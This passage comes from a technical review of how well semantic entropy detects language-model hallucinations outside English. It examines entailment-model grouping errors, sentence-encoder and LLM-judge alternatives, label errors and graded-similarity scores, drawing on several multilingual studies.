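#### Why Mu-SHROOM can't easily test semantic entropy

Computing an AUROC requires both correct and incorrect answers, but Mu-SHROOM has almost no correct ones because the organisers picked answers that seemed to contain errors. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026), which tests a different uncertainty score on this data, reports three to seven error-free answers per language set.

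With 147 wrong answers and three right ones, as in Chinese, a method no better than chance would get an AUROC between about 0.17 and 0.83 in 95% of cases. With seven right answers, as in Arabic, the range is still about 0.28 to 0.72. A difference of 20 points between two languages could therefore easily be due to chance. The data could still be useful for studying grouping errors, since anyone can sample new answers to the same questions and ask native speakers to group them.

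### Tests in Amharic and South African languages

The closest thing to an entailment-based consistency check in a low-resource language comes from *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026). The paper proposes a detector based on a language model's internal states and compares it with 13 other methods, one of which uses an entailment model to score consistency. In English, that method had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.63 across two language models and two datasets.

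They then translated the datasets into French, Bengali and Amharic, but for these languages they report only the best earlier method's score, without naming the method. If they ran the entailment check in every language, it scored no higher than this. On TriviaQA in Amharic, the best earlier method reached 0.54 with Mistral-7B and 0.53 with Llama-2-7B. The entailment check scored 0.61 and 0.59 in English, so in Amharic it would have lost at least six points with each model and come close to chance.

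The entailment model is not clearly the cause, however. The best earlier method in English, which uses internal states and no entailment model, scored 0.85 on TriviaQA with Mistral-7B, but no method scored above 0.54 in Amharic. Alvi and colleagues point out that both language models recall facts poorly in Amharic, which would hurt any method that relies on their answers or internal states.

Language models are also worse at detecting factual errors in low-resource languages. *Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) tested four models on government texts containing false dates, names, numbers and places. The models found up to 23.6% fewer of the errors in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho than in English. Giving them background knowledge reduced the gap by 59% on average, which suggests that much of it came from missing facts. The study did not test grouping answers by meaning, so it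 is only indirect evidence about semantic entropy.

### Evidence that entailment models can work outside English

Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, found that a multilingual entailment model was hard to beat at identifying faulty paraphrases and translations. Each test item has a source sentence and two paraphrases or translations, and the task is to pick the one that the source does not entail. The researchers made most of the faulty versions with edits such as changing a name, number, date or tense, or adding a negation.

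The entailment model, a variant of XLM-R, scored an F1 of 0.90 on English paraphrases. Llama 3 70B averaged 0.86 over six prompts, though it beat the entailment model with three of them. On Swedish paraphrases, the entailment model did better than every language model tested, with every prompt. Language models did better on translation between English and German or French, except from French into English. So multilingual entailment models can detect small factual changes in Swedish, and over-merging such answers need not be a problem.

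The task is easier than grouping, though, because the classifier only has to give the faulty version a lower entailment score than the good one. If the good version gets 0.95 and the faulty one 0.90, the classifier chooses correctly, but both scores pass the usual 0.5 threshold, so semantic entropy could put the two answers in the same group. Gogoulou and colleagues also tested only four languages, none of them low-resource and all covered by XLM-R's pretraining text.

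### Direct measurements of grouping errors

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures over-splitting or over-merging by language, reports the number of answer groups by language, or compares a classifier's groups with those of native speakers. The search covered semantic entropy with multilingual entailment models, semantic entropy in low-resource languages and in Arabic, and the systems entered in Mu-SHROOM. It did not cover Chinese, Hindi, Swahili, Korean and Vietnamese individually, so such a study may exist for one of these languages.

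The closest studies are the two from the previous section. Datta and colleagues covered languages other than English but used sentence embeddings instead of an entailment model. Lamb and colleagues audited the groups an entailment model produced, but only in English.

A native speaker could measure the link rate with little work by collecting pairs of sampled answers that mean the same thing, each pair from a different question, and counting how many the classifier links. With about 70 pairs in each of two languages, a real difference between link rates of 0.85 and 0.65 would be statistically significant about 80% of the time. Measuring the false-link rate would need a second set of pairs whose answers differ in meaning. This set would have to be larger because false links should be rarer and even a rate of 2% can matter.

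## Is the entailment model the main cause of poor uncertainty estimates in low-resource languages?

The entailment model is probably not the main cause, although nobody has tested this directly. If it were, uncertainty scores that don't group answers should hold up much better than semantic entropy in low-resource languages, but mostly they don't. A direct test would apply several grouping methods to the same sampled answers in each language and compare how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The closest published study grouped answers only with a sentence encoder and used no entailment model.

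### Semantic entropy with a sentence encoder

Datta and colleagues ran four language models (Mistral with 7 and 24 billion parameters, Llama with 8 and 70 billion) in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. In each language they asked roughly 2,500 questions on capitals, 2,500 on countries and 2,400 on official languages. For each question they took one answer at temperature 0, which they marked right or wrong, and 20 more at temperature 1. They grouped the 20 with the LaBSE sentence encoder, using a similarity threshold of 0.75, and weighted each group by the token probabilities of its answers.

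They also ran two other detectors on the same questions. The n-gram version of SelfCheckGPT scores the marked answer by how closely its word sequences match those in the sampled answers, without grouping the answers. The other is a trained probe, a small classifier that takes the language model's internal activations as input and learns from right and wrong answers in the same language. The averages below are calculated from the figures for the four models and three kinds of question.

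| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers marked right | 79% | 63% | 36% | 29% | 30% |
| AUROC, semantic entropy with LaBSE | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| AUROC, n-gram SelfCheckGPT | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| AUROC, trained probe | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

In Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, the models get less than half as many questions right as in English. Semantic entropy loses about 6 points of AUROC in these languages, the n-gram check about 7 and the probe about 4. Semantic entropy therefore loses no more AUROC than the n-gram check, which also uses sampling but skips the grouping step.

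The n-gram check is an imperfect control, however. It depends on exact wording, so spelling variants hurt it much as they would hurt a poor entailment model. It was also unstable. Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10, 15 and 20 samples and describe the variation as tiny, but their standard errors for the n-gram check reach 0.25 with one of the Mistral models. Llama 8B gave stable results on the factual questions, and the comparison comes out the same way there, with semantic entropy losing 8 points on average in the three languages and the n-gram check losing 9.

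The probe gives another rough estimate, since it beats semantic entropy by 10 points in English and by 12 in the three lower-resource languages. If the probe's own loss reflects everything that goes wrong before grouping, only about 2 of the 6 points that semantic entropy loses are specific to it. But the probe had the advantage of learning from labelled answers in each language. When Datta and colleagues trained one version only on English answers about capitals, its AUROC fell from 0.80 in English to between 0.52 and 0.56 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, even though it does not group answers.

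The German results best fit the explanation that semantic entropy groups answers incorrectly, because semantic entropy loses 6 points in German while the other two detectors gain a little. German has plenty of training text, so a shortage of text can't explain the loss. The similarity threshold may be the cause, since native speakers helped choose it and the research team had native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Urdu but only an intermediate speaker of German. This is a guess, because the robustness checks on semantic entropy varied the number of samples but not the threshold.

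The loss also depends on the kind of question. On capitals, semantic entropy's score falls from 0.71 in English to about 0.60 in the three languages. On countries it falls from 0.77 to 0.70, and on official languages it barely changes. Many of the capitals are small county seats whose names have no settled spelling in Hindi or Bengali, so the larger loss there could come from the encoder treating spelling variants of one name as different answers. But the probe, which never compares answers, also loses 5 to 9 points on capitals, so part of the loss must come from the answering model or the labels.

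The study doesn't use an entailment model, so it can't show whether an English-trained classifier would have done worse than LaBSE, or whether a good multilingual one would have done better. It does show that the loss persists without an entailment model, which counts modestly against the claim that the entailment model is the weak link. But LaBSE may also group answers badly in these languages, and the AUROC figures can't show whether it does.

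### A ratio that flatters weak detectors

Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors are fairly robust across languages, and they support this with a ratio called TPHR. For a language L it is

TPHR(L) = log₁₀( |accuracy(English) − accuracy(L)| / |AUROC(English) − AUROC(L)| )

A value of 0 means accuracy and AUROC changed by the same number of points, and a value of 1 means accuracy changed by ten times as many. For semantic entropy on Bengali capitals, accuracy falls from 77% to 28% (49 points) and AUROC from 0.71 to 0.61 (10 points). The ratio is 4.9, and its base-10 logarithm is 0.69.

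A high value can still mean poor detection because accuracy and AUROC have different scales. Accuracy can fall to zero, but an AUROC of 0.5 is already no better than chance. In English, semantic entropy was 21 points above chance on capitals, so a loss of 10 points removes 48% of its useful signal. Accuracy lost 64% of its value. Measured this way, the detector degraded only slightly less than the model it was checking.

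A detector can be rated strongly robust even if it works in no language. On multiple-choice humanities questions with Llama 70B, where each answer was a letter and a short explanation, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 in English, German and Bengali, and 0.56 in Hindi. The difference between Bengali and English is zero, which makes the ratio undefined, and Datta and colleagues interpret this case as strong robustness. Random guessing would get the same rating, because its AUROC is 0.5 in every language.

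The ratio also improves when the answering model gets worse. If the model's accuracy in Bengali fell and the detector's AUROC stayed the same, TPHR would rise. Because both differences are absolute values, a 5-point gain in the detector's AUROC also produces the same value as a 5-point loss. The underlying finding, that AUROC falls by fewer points than accuracy does, is sound but narrow, and an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions is still weak.

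### Scores that never group answers

Multiple-choice questions can test uncertainty estimates without an entailment model, because each answer is a letter. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) defined a model's confidence as the probability it gives to the option it chooses. The paper tested eight families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on MMMLU, a set of exam questions translated by humans into other languages. In all eight families, AUROC was lower outside English, by an average of 10 points. The gap ranged from 6 points for Aya, which its developers built to be multilingual, to 16 for Llama 3.

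| Language | Llama 3 | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| French | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| German | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Hindi | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Swahili | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Bengali | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Yoruba | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Zhou and colleagues tested 122 languages on Belebele, the reading test, and found that Llama 3's AUROC rises with the amount of web text in a language (rank correlation 0.66). Llama 3 answered only 23% of the Chinese questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing, so something in the setup probably failed for Chinese. Leaving Chinese out shrinks Llama 3's gap by only about a point.

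Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) found a similar decline in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, where a classifier labels sentences as complex or simple and no answers are generated. Uncertainty scores based on the classifier's output probabilities did well on familiar kinds of text in high-resource languages but were less reliable in low-resource settings.

These results are the strongest evidence against the claim that the entailment model is the main cause, because the scores fall sharply even when there are no answers to group. In the *Nature* paper on semantic entropy, grouping English answers by meaning added about 10 points of AUROC over entropy computed on strings. An entailment model that missed every paraphrase would lose roughly that gain, and Zhou and colleagues found an average loss of the same size with no grouping at all. Even the worst possible over-splitting might therefore do no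 more harm than the answering model's own unreliability, though over-merging could do more. This comparison gives only an order of magnitude because the results come from different models and tasks.

#### Evidence that the signal can survive

Other studies found that uncertainty scores that don't group answers by meaning have a similar AUROC outside English. *MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested three such scores in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai on trivia, arithmetic, common sense and science. The scores were the average token probability of the answer, the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true, and the model's stated numerical confidence. Averaged over scores and tasks, GPT-3.5 had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.71 in every language, and Llama 3.1 between 0.64 and 0.68.

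However, calibration got worse. A score is well calibrated if answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. GPT-3.5's error was 23% in English and 41% in Thai. A model can therefore rank its answers equally well in two languages and still need a different threshold in each.

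Two differences may explain why Zhou and colleagues found a drop in AUROC and Xue and colleagues didn't. Xue and colleagues included no low-resource languages, and they call Thai their only middle-resource one. They also discarded questions whose translations didn't match across languages, which cut their trivia set from 2,000 questions to 1,238 and probably removed many hard-to-translate names.

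*Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) reports a similar result for free-text answers. On translated search questions, the average token probability of Qwen3 8B's answers had an AUROC of 0.81 in Spanish, 0.79 in Russian and 0.81 in Japanese, although the model answered only 18%, 13% and 12% of the questions correctly. The model's stated confidence had a lower AUROC, which fell from 0.75 in Spanish to 0.67 in Japanese.

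These two studies do not rule out the claim that the entailment model is the weak link. If semantic entropy lost several points in Japanese or Thai on the same questions, the grouping step would be the likely cause, since the other scores hold steady. But neither study tested semantic entropy, and Xue and colleagues left out all sampling-based methods because of the computation they require. Neither study provides evidence about Yoruba or Amharic.

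### The model that writes the answers

Uncertainty estimates may be less reliable when a language model has to write in a language it saw little of in training. In *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (2026), Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues tested nine uncertainty scores on multiple-choice questions in 22 languages, with models writing out long reasoning before answering. The scores were less reliable in low-resource languages. The gap with high-resource languages closed when the question stayed in the low-resource language but the model reasoned in English. The researchers conclude that models mostly understand questions in these languages but have trouble generating text in them.

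For multiple-choice questions, this is strong evidence that the problem starts before any entailment model could be involved. It doesn't show how much a poor entailment model would worsen uncertainty estimates for free-text answers. Simply repeating the experiment with semantic entropy wouldn't show this either, because if the model both reasons and answers in English, the entailment model also receives English text, and an improvement could come from either change. Asking the model to reason in English and answer in Yoruba would separate these effects. If semantic entropy then improved, most of the improvement would be due to the answering model.

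Other evidence suggests that models sometimes misunderstand the question itself. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) includes a Swahili word problem in which the number of one cat's kittens is three times another number in the text. The model multiplied the wrong number by three. Its reasoning included doubts about the Swahili wording, which its final answer left out. English prompts don't help in every language. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which English instructions beat instructions in the target language in three of four languages, with a lot of variation.

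Script alone can change how well a model answers. Galyukshev and Alimova (2026), in *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*, gave 11 models the same questions in two scripts for four Turkic languages. In Kazakh, nine of the models did better in Cyrillic than in Latin script, with an average difference of 7.6 percentage points. Only the letters changed, so the difference must come from how the models process the script. This result is about accuracy and is only indirect evidence about uncertainty scores.

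The earlier results on biographies and Amharic trivia also point to the answering model.

### Wrong answers that don't vary

If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, semantic entropy is zero however well the classifier works. One can calculate how much this matters. Suppose the grouping is perfect, every right answer comes from a unanimous sample, and a share s of the wrong answers does too. Those wrong answers tie with the right ones, and a tie counts as half a success, so

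AUROC = 1 − s/2

In the table by Datta and colleagues, semantic entropy has an average AUROC of 0.72 in English and 0.66 in the other languages. These averages correspond to s = 0.56 and s = 0.68. If models repeated 68 of every 100 wrong answers in the other languages, compared with 56 in English, that would account for the whole loss without any grouping errors.

It is unclear whether models repeat the same wrong answer more often in low-resource languages. A model that misreads a Swahili question the same way each time would do so. But Zhou and colleagues found that Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, which suggests that its answers vary, while Aya was overconfident in every language, including English. The results for Llama 70B in Urdu are also evidence against repeated errors. Semantic entropy averaged 0.73 on the factual questions in Urdu and 0.68 in English, although the model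 got 42% of the Urdu questions right and 86% of the English ones. Perhaps its few errors in English were mistakes it had learned, while in Urdu it was often guessing, which semantic entropy detects well.

Part of s is easy to measure without an entailment model, by counting the wrong answers for which all 20 samples are identical strings. If the share of such answers were much higher in Bengali than in English, repeated errors would explain much of the loss.

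### Token probabilities

Tokenization also distorts versions of semantic entropy that weight groups by token probability. These versions usually average log-probabilities over an answer's tokens, and words in low-resource languages tend to have more tokens. Once a model has produced the first token of a name, the remaining tokens are nearly certain, so including them in the average pushes every answer's probability towards 1.

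Suppose 20 samples contain one name 16 times and another four times, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If each name is a single token, the groups have weights of 16 × 0.8 and 4 × 0.2, and the score is 0.22. Now suppose each name takes five tokens, where the first token keeps its probability and the other four have 0.98 each. The geometric means of the token probabilities are then 0.94 and 0.71, and the score doubles to 0.44, although the answers and groups are the same. The discrete version, which only counts answers, gives 0.50 both times.

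Names in a language differ in how many tokens they have, so the distortion differs between questions and can change their ranking. If every name had the same number of tokens, the distortion would mainly affect thresholds carried over from English.

There is some evidence that token-level uncertainty differs between languages for reasons other than knowledge. Datta and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's first token on the capitals questions and found averages of 0.36 in English, 1.01 in Hindi and 1.47 in Bengali. Most of that difference could be real uncertainty, since the models also knew less in Hindi and Bengali. But Llama 8B got 28% of the capitals right in both Bengali and Urdu, and its first-token entropy was 1.66 in Bengali and only 0.61 in Urdu. Its semantic entropy AUROC was nearly the same in the two languages, at 0.60 and 0.58. So a large difference in token-level uncertainty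 had little effect on how well semantic entropy ranked the answers, which weakens the case for token probabilities as a major cause of the poor estimates.

Galyukshev and Alimova found that token-level uncertainty varies more from question to question in languages that a model handles badly. The spread of scores from a single pass through the model predicted accuracy better than their average did in 21 of 25 comparisons, but the spread of scores based on ten samples did so in only 4 of 20. The sampling scores measured word overlap, so these results don't test grouping by meaning, but they suggest that sampling evens out some of the erratic behaviour of token probabilities.

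Comparing the discrete and weighted versions on the same answers and groups would measure this effect in any language. McCabe and colleagues found little difference between the two in English, where most names take few tokens.

### Labels that mark right answers wrong

Spelling variants can also cause errors in the labels used to compute AUROC. When Datta and colleagues checked their string-match rule against human judgement, agreement was 90% to 100% in English and 78% to 96% in the other languages, depending on the type of question. Each figure is based on 50 answers from Llama 70B, so the 78% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

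Outside English, most of the errors were right answers that the rule marked wrong. For example, the Bengali reference answer for Kingstown was কিংস্টাউন and the model wrote কিংসটাউন, which differs only in how two letters join. In English, the errors tended to be wrong answers that the rule marked right. When asked for the capital of Houghton County, the model named the wrong town, but the rule accepted its answer because it repeated the county's name, which contains the correct answer, Houghton.

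The effect on AUROC can be large. If a share q of the answers marked wrong are really right, and these mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, then

measured AUROC = (1 − q) × true AUROC + q × 0.5

Agreement was lowest, at 78%, for Bengali questions about official languages, where the rule marked 40% of Llama 70B's answers right. If all the disagreements were right answers marked wrong, then 22 of every 60 answers the rule marked wrong were right, and q is 0.37. A true AUROC of 0.80 would then be measured as 0.69. In English, agreement on the same questions was 100%, so the measured AUROC would stay at 0.80. Labeling errors alone could therefore produce an 11-point gap between the two languages.

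They would also exaggerate the fall in accuracy. Llama 70B's score on these questions drops from 87% in English to 40% in Bengali, but on the same assumption its true accuracy in Bengali would be 62%. The loss would then be 25 points instead of 47, and the numerator of the TPHR ratio would shrink accordingly.

Label errors can be related to the uncertainty score, though. Spelling variants can both raise a question's score and make its label wrong, so label errors can hide a grouping problem as well as look like one.

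Using a language model as the judge reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. Kyriakou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 models mark the answers in their study and compared the marks with those of two native speakers per language. The models' marks matched the speakers' on 90% of answers overall. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.75 to 0.83 in most languages but only 0.65 in Japanese, where almost all the errors were right answers marked wrong.

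Label errors can't be the whole explanation either. Zhou and colleagues found lower AUROC outside English in all eight model families, even on multiple-choice questions, which have unambiguous answers.

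## What can replace the entailment model, and how should one choose for a given language?

Semantic entropy needs a way to group answers that mean the same thing. An entailment model can do this, but so can sentence embeddings, a general-purpose language model, or a small classifier trained to recognise equivalent answers. Some newer methods skip the grouping and measure how similar the answers are. There seems to be no published comparison of these options on the same answers in a low-resource language, so anyone working in one has to test the candidates on a few hundred pairs of answers judged by native speakers.

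The options differ in how much computation they need. The table counts model runs for one question with ten differently worded answers. Short answers often repeat, which lowers every count.

| Method | Model runs for ten answers | What one has to choose or train |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, one representative per group | up to 90 | the classifier |
| Sentence embeddings | 10 | the encoder and a similarity threshold |
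| Language model as judge | up to 45, or 90 if it checks each direction | the model and the prompt |
| Distilled classifier | 45 if it compares all pairs | a teacher model, training pairs and a small model |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 90 | an entailment model and the kernel settings |
| Pairwise similarity without groups | 0, 10 or 90 | the similarity measure and its scale |

### Sentence embeddings with a similarity threshold

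The similarity of two sentence embeddings is usually the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way. Answers with a similarity above some threshold go in the same group. The encoder processes each answer only once, and comparing the embeddings takes almost no compute.

In English, a sentence encoder can work about as well as an entailment model. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal et al., 2026) replaced DeBERTa with an English sentence encoder that reads each answer together with the question. Across four language models and five sets of English questions, this method had the best or tied-for-best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations. Its margins over ordinary semantic entropy were small. On TriviaQA it scored 0.796 against 0.791 with Falcon and 0.801 against 0.784 with LLaMA 2, and the reported uncertainty on each figure is 0.02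 to 0.03.

This method would have two problems in a low-resource language. First, Raveendran and colleagues tuned its settings for each model and dataset by picking the values with the highest AUROC, which requires questions with answers labelled right or wrong. Few low-resource languages have such datasets. Second, the algorithm considers only groupings with at least two groups, unless all the embeddings are practically identical. If a model gives one name in two spellings, the answers will therefore always form two or more groups. With probabilities estimated from counts, the score can't be lower than 0.33, although the correct score is 0. A rule that merges all the answers when every similarity is high enough would fix this.

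*Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) reports the opposite result for a related uncertainty method that also groups answers. Entailment grouping beat three kinds of embeddings, including those from a multilingual encoder, in most configurations. The paper tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which may have been too low. Raveendran and colleagues limited the average distance between a group's answers and its central answer, and the limits they selected averaged 0.11 for Falcon and 0.23 for the chat version of LLaMA 2. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × the cosine, so these limits correspond to similarities of about 0.99 and 0.97. All ten texts contain the same question, which probably raises every similarity.

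A threshold therefore can't be copied from one setup to another. Datta and colleagues used 0.75 with LaBSE. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), which detects faulty translations from Sinhala into English, uses the same encoder but treats a similarity below 0.80 as a difference in meaning. A pair with a similarity of 0.78 would be equivalent under the first threshold but not the second. The comparisons also differ, since Datta and colleagues matched answers in the same language and *Fact over Fiction* matches a sentence with its translation.

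The main risk is over-merging, because general encoders often give high similarity to answers that share a topic but differ in the key fact. In a language missing from the encoder's training text, the vectors may carry so little meaning that answers could be wrongly merged or wrongly split. The closest direct test outside English, by Datta and colleagues with LaBSE, doesn't show how much of the AUROC loss came from grouping errors.

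Leaderboards are a weak guide for choosing an encoder. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) shows that rankings can change with the datasets included and the way scores are combined, though encoders built on large language models tended to rank highest. *ALEE* (2026) is more relevant to grouping answers because it tests encoders on minimal pairs, texts that differ in one small detail, in languages including Nepali, Northern Sotho, Nuer and Chichewa. However, these pairs are not sampled answers to questions, so a good score is only indirect evidence that an encoder will group such answers well.

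### A language model as the judge

One can also show a language model the question and two answers and ask whether the answers agree. Liang and colleagues call this more flexible than an entailment model. The prompt can define agreement as giving the same fact, so that "Paris" and "Paris, the largest city in France" count as equivalent. It can also include instructions to ignore spelling variants or convert dates between calendars. This method requires a much larger model and many calls. Comparing one pair at a time could take 45,000 calls for 1,000 questions with ten differently worded answers each.

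On the English POTATO questions, GPT-4o-mini's groups matched a person's about as well as DeBERTa's did. There is much less evidence for low-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews 33 papers that use language models as evaluators in multilingual settings. At least half of the languages were low-resource in only eight of them, and six of those focus on South Asia. A language model judge for Wolof or Quechua would therefore have had little published testing.

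Judges can also reach different verdicts on the same content in different languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures this with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, but its kappa was at most 0.54 on yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 on grades. It wasn't always the most accurate judge, and a model fine-tuned on multilingual data gave no clear improvement. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well be more consistent.

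Asking the judge in several languages and taking a vote may not help. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), this gave unstable results and did much worse than a single judge on two of the tests. Training the judge to give consistent verdicts across languages worked better, especially in low- and middle-resource languages.

#### A multilingual judge checked against people

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) checked an open multilingual judge, M-Prometheus-14B, against human raters in six languages. The judge marked answers right or wrong by comparing them with a reference answer, which is close to deciding whether two answers agree. It matched the human ratings on 80.3% of the 935 sampled responses that the raters could judge.

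On free-text questions about local history, geography and culture, the judge marked the same share of English and Korean answers correct as the raters did. Its share was 11.3 percentage points lower than theirs in Chinese and 14.0 points lower in Hindi. With about 50 responses per language, the Hindi gap is about seven answers, so its size is uncertain. If the judge is equally strict when it compares two sampled answers, it would split Hindi answers with the same meaning into separate clusters, but not English ones, and the Hindi entropy scores would be too high.

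On multiple-choice questions, the same judge was too lenient instead of too strict. It marked 66.0% of the answers right, while the raters marked 37.9% right. Using its marks would have reduced the accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 19.8 points to 3.8.

The judge was least reliable on responses that mixed languages, agreeing with the raters on 70.2% of them, compared with 81.5% of responses in the requested language and 74.3% of those in another language. The program couldn't extract a verdict from some of the judge's outputs, and Yeom and colleagues counted these as wrong answers. Unreadable outputs and borderline scores, taken together, were most frequent when the prompt asked for Hindi. The equivalent default in a grouping program is to treat an unreadable verdict as "not equivalent". This would split answers into too many groups more often in languages where the judge's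 output is harder to parse, so such cases are worth counting separately.

#### Consistent and wrong in Thai

An LLM that judges entailment consistently can still be too inaccurate to use. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) compares legal tasks with XNLI, which consists of ordinary sentence pairs. Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters labelled 300 XNLI pairs per language in each of 30 runs, and the researchers scored the majority label for each pair. Accuracy was 52% in English, 47% in Bulgarian, 45% in Greek, 43% in French, 41% in Spanish and 34% in Thai, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

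Its Thai labels were nevertheless unusually stable, with a larger gap between the most common label for a pair and the next most common than in any other language. This is because the model labelled almost every Thai pair "entailment", so it was nearly always right on entailment pairs and nearly always wrong on the rest. Ioannou and colleagues guess that the model defaults to "entailment" as a safe option when uncertain, but they say the real reason is hard to establish.

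Grouping Thai answers with this model would put nearly all the answers to each question in one group. Every semantic entropy score would be close to 0, and the AUROC close to 0.5. This is an inference from the labels, since Ioannou and colleagues did not group answers. The link rate would be close to 100%, so a check that used only equivalent answers would make the judge look excellent. Rerunning the judge to see whether its verdicts change would be just as misleadingly reassuring.

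The error in Thai can't be predicted from English tests either. In Liu's English test, a Llama 3.2 model over-split heavily, the opposite of what the Thai labels imply, though the task and prompt were different. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a larger model that Ioannou and colleagues also tested, scored 73% in English and 56% in Thai, and its labels varied more between runs in Thai. Low accuracy came with unstable labels in Gemini but stable labels in Llama, so stable labels are weak evidence that a judge is right.

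### A small classifier trained on a language model's labels

A large judge can label a sample of pairs, and a small classifier can learn from those labels to label the rest, a method called distillation. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how uncertain language models are when they translate ambiguous Chinese sentences into English.

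Mo and colleagues found that ordinary entailment models did not work well on these translations, because a small change of wording can alter the meaning, as with "Fully enclosed space" and "All enclosed space". They considered a large language model more reliable for such cases but too expensive to run on every pair. Eleven models each produced 50 translations of every sentence, giving up to 550 translations and about 151,000 pairs per sentence. The researchers had GPT-4.1 label 200,000 pairs in total and used the labels to fine-tune an entailment model.

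The new classifier has only two labels, "equivalent" and "not equivalent", so it doesn't have to run once in each direction, and it avoids the mismatch between entailment and having the same answer. The researchers also compared all pairs before forming groups, so the grouping doesn't depend on a single representative.

The evidence that the classifier groups translations well is indirect. For all 11 models and on both datasets, translations of ambiguous sentences had higher semantic entropy than translations of unambiguous ones. With all the models' outputs pooled, the averages were 1.29 for ambiguous sentences and 1.01 for unambiguous ones on one dataset, and 0.66 and 0.53 on the other. Good grouping should produce this pattern, but so could a classifier that missed many paraphrases, if ambiguous sentences lead to more varied wording. Mo and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy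 or compare it with the original entailment model.

The texts in their groups were English, so the method has not been tested on answers in a low-resource language. Using it there requires a teacher that judges the language well and a small model whose pretraining text included the language, such as AfroXLMR-76L for many African languages. The small model would learn the teacher's mistakes along with its correct labels. If the teacher merged almost everything, as the Thai Llama did, the small model would too. Labels from native speakers on a few hundred pairs can show whether the teacher is good enough before anyone pays for labels on 200,000.

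### Graded similarity instead of groups

Grouping treats two answers as either the same or different. If the threshold is 0.5, a pair with an entailment probability of 0.49 is separated and a pair with 0.51 is joined. Graded methods use the similarity itself.

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, arrange the similarities between all the answers in a matrix and rescale it so that the numbers on its diagonal add up to 1. Their score is the von Neumann entropy of this matrix, which comes from quantum physics:

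VNE = −Σ λ log λ

The λ are the matrix's eigenvalues, which add up to 1 like probabilities. If the similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between groups, the result equals discrete semantic entropy. Nikitin and colleagues prove that their method can reproduce semantic entropy for any grouping.

Suppose ten answers use two wordings, five times each, and the similarity between the wordings is a. The normalized similarity matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues, (1 + a)/2 and (1 − a)/2, and their entropy falls from 0.59 at a = 0.45 to 0.53 at a = 0.55. If one instead clusters the answers using a threshold of 0.5, semantic entropy falls from 0.69 to 0 between the same two values. Graded scores are therefore much less sensitive to small errors near the threshold.

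Graded scores don't help when the similarities are wrong by a lot. If a classifier gives two spellings of one name a similarity of 0.1, the graded score is 0.69, as bad as a missed link. The score can also be too low. If a model answers "1971" five times and "1972" five times, and an encoder gives the two answers a similarity of 0.91, the graded score is 0.18, although the model is evenly split between two years. The encoder in the earlier English test gave that similarity on average when only the key fact differed. All of these scores are calculated from a simplified matrix.

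Nikitin and colleagues use a more elaborate matrix. They treat the answers as points in a network whose connections come from an entailment model, and let "heat" spread along the connections. Two answers can then count as similar because both resemble a third, which could repair some missed links between short and long versions of the same answer. They also allow a weighted mixture of matrices from several models. This might suit languages where the available classifiers have different strengths, but nobody seems to have tested it in such a language.

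Kernel Language Entropy still uses an entailment model and changes only what happens after the model has run. It needs the model's output for every pair of answers in both directions, so it takes at least as much computation as ordinary semantic entropy.

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, use pairwise similarity in a simpler way. For n answers, their score is

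SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(i, j)/τ)

where f(i, j) is the similarity between answers i and j, and τ sets how strongly high similarities dominate. The similarity can come from an entailment model, from sentence embeddings or from ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. With word overlap, the method needs no model beyond the one that wrote the answers, though spelling variants and changing word endings would lower the overlap.

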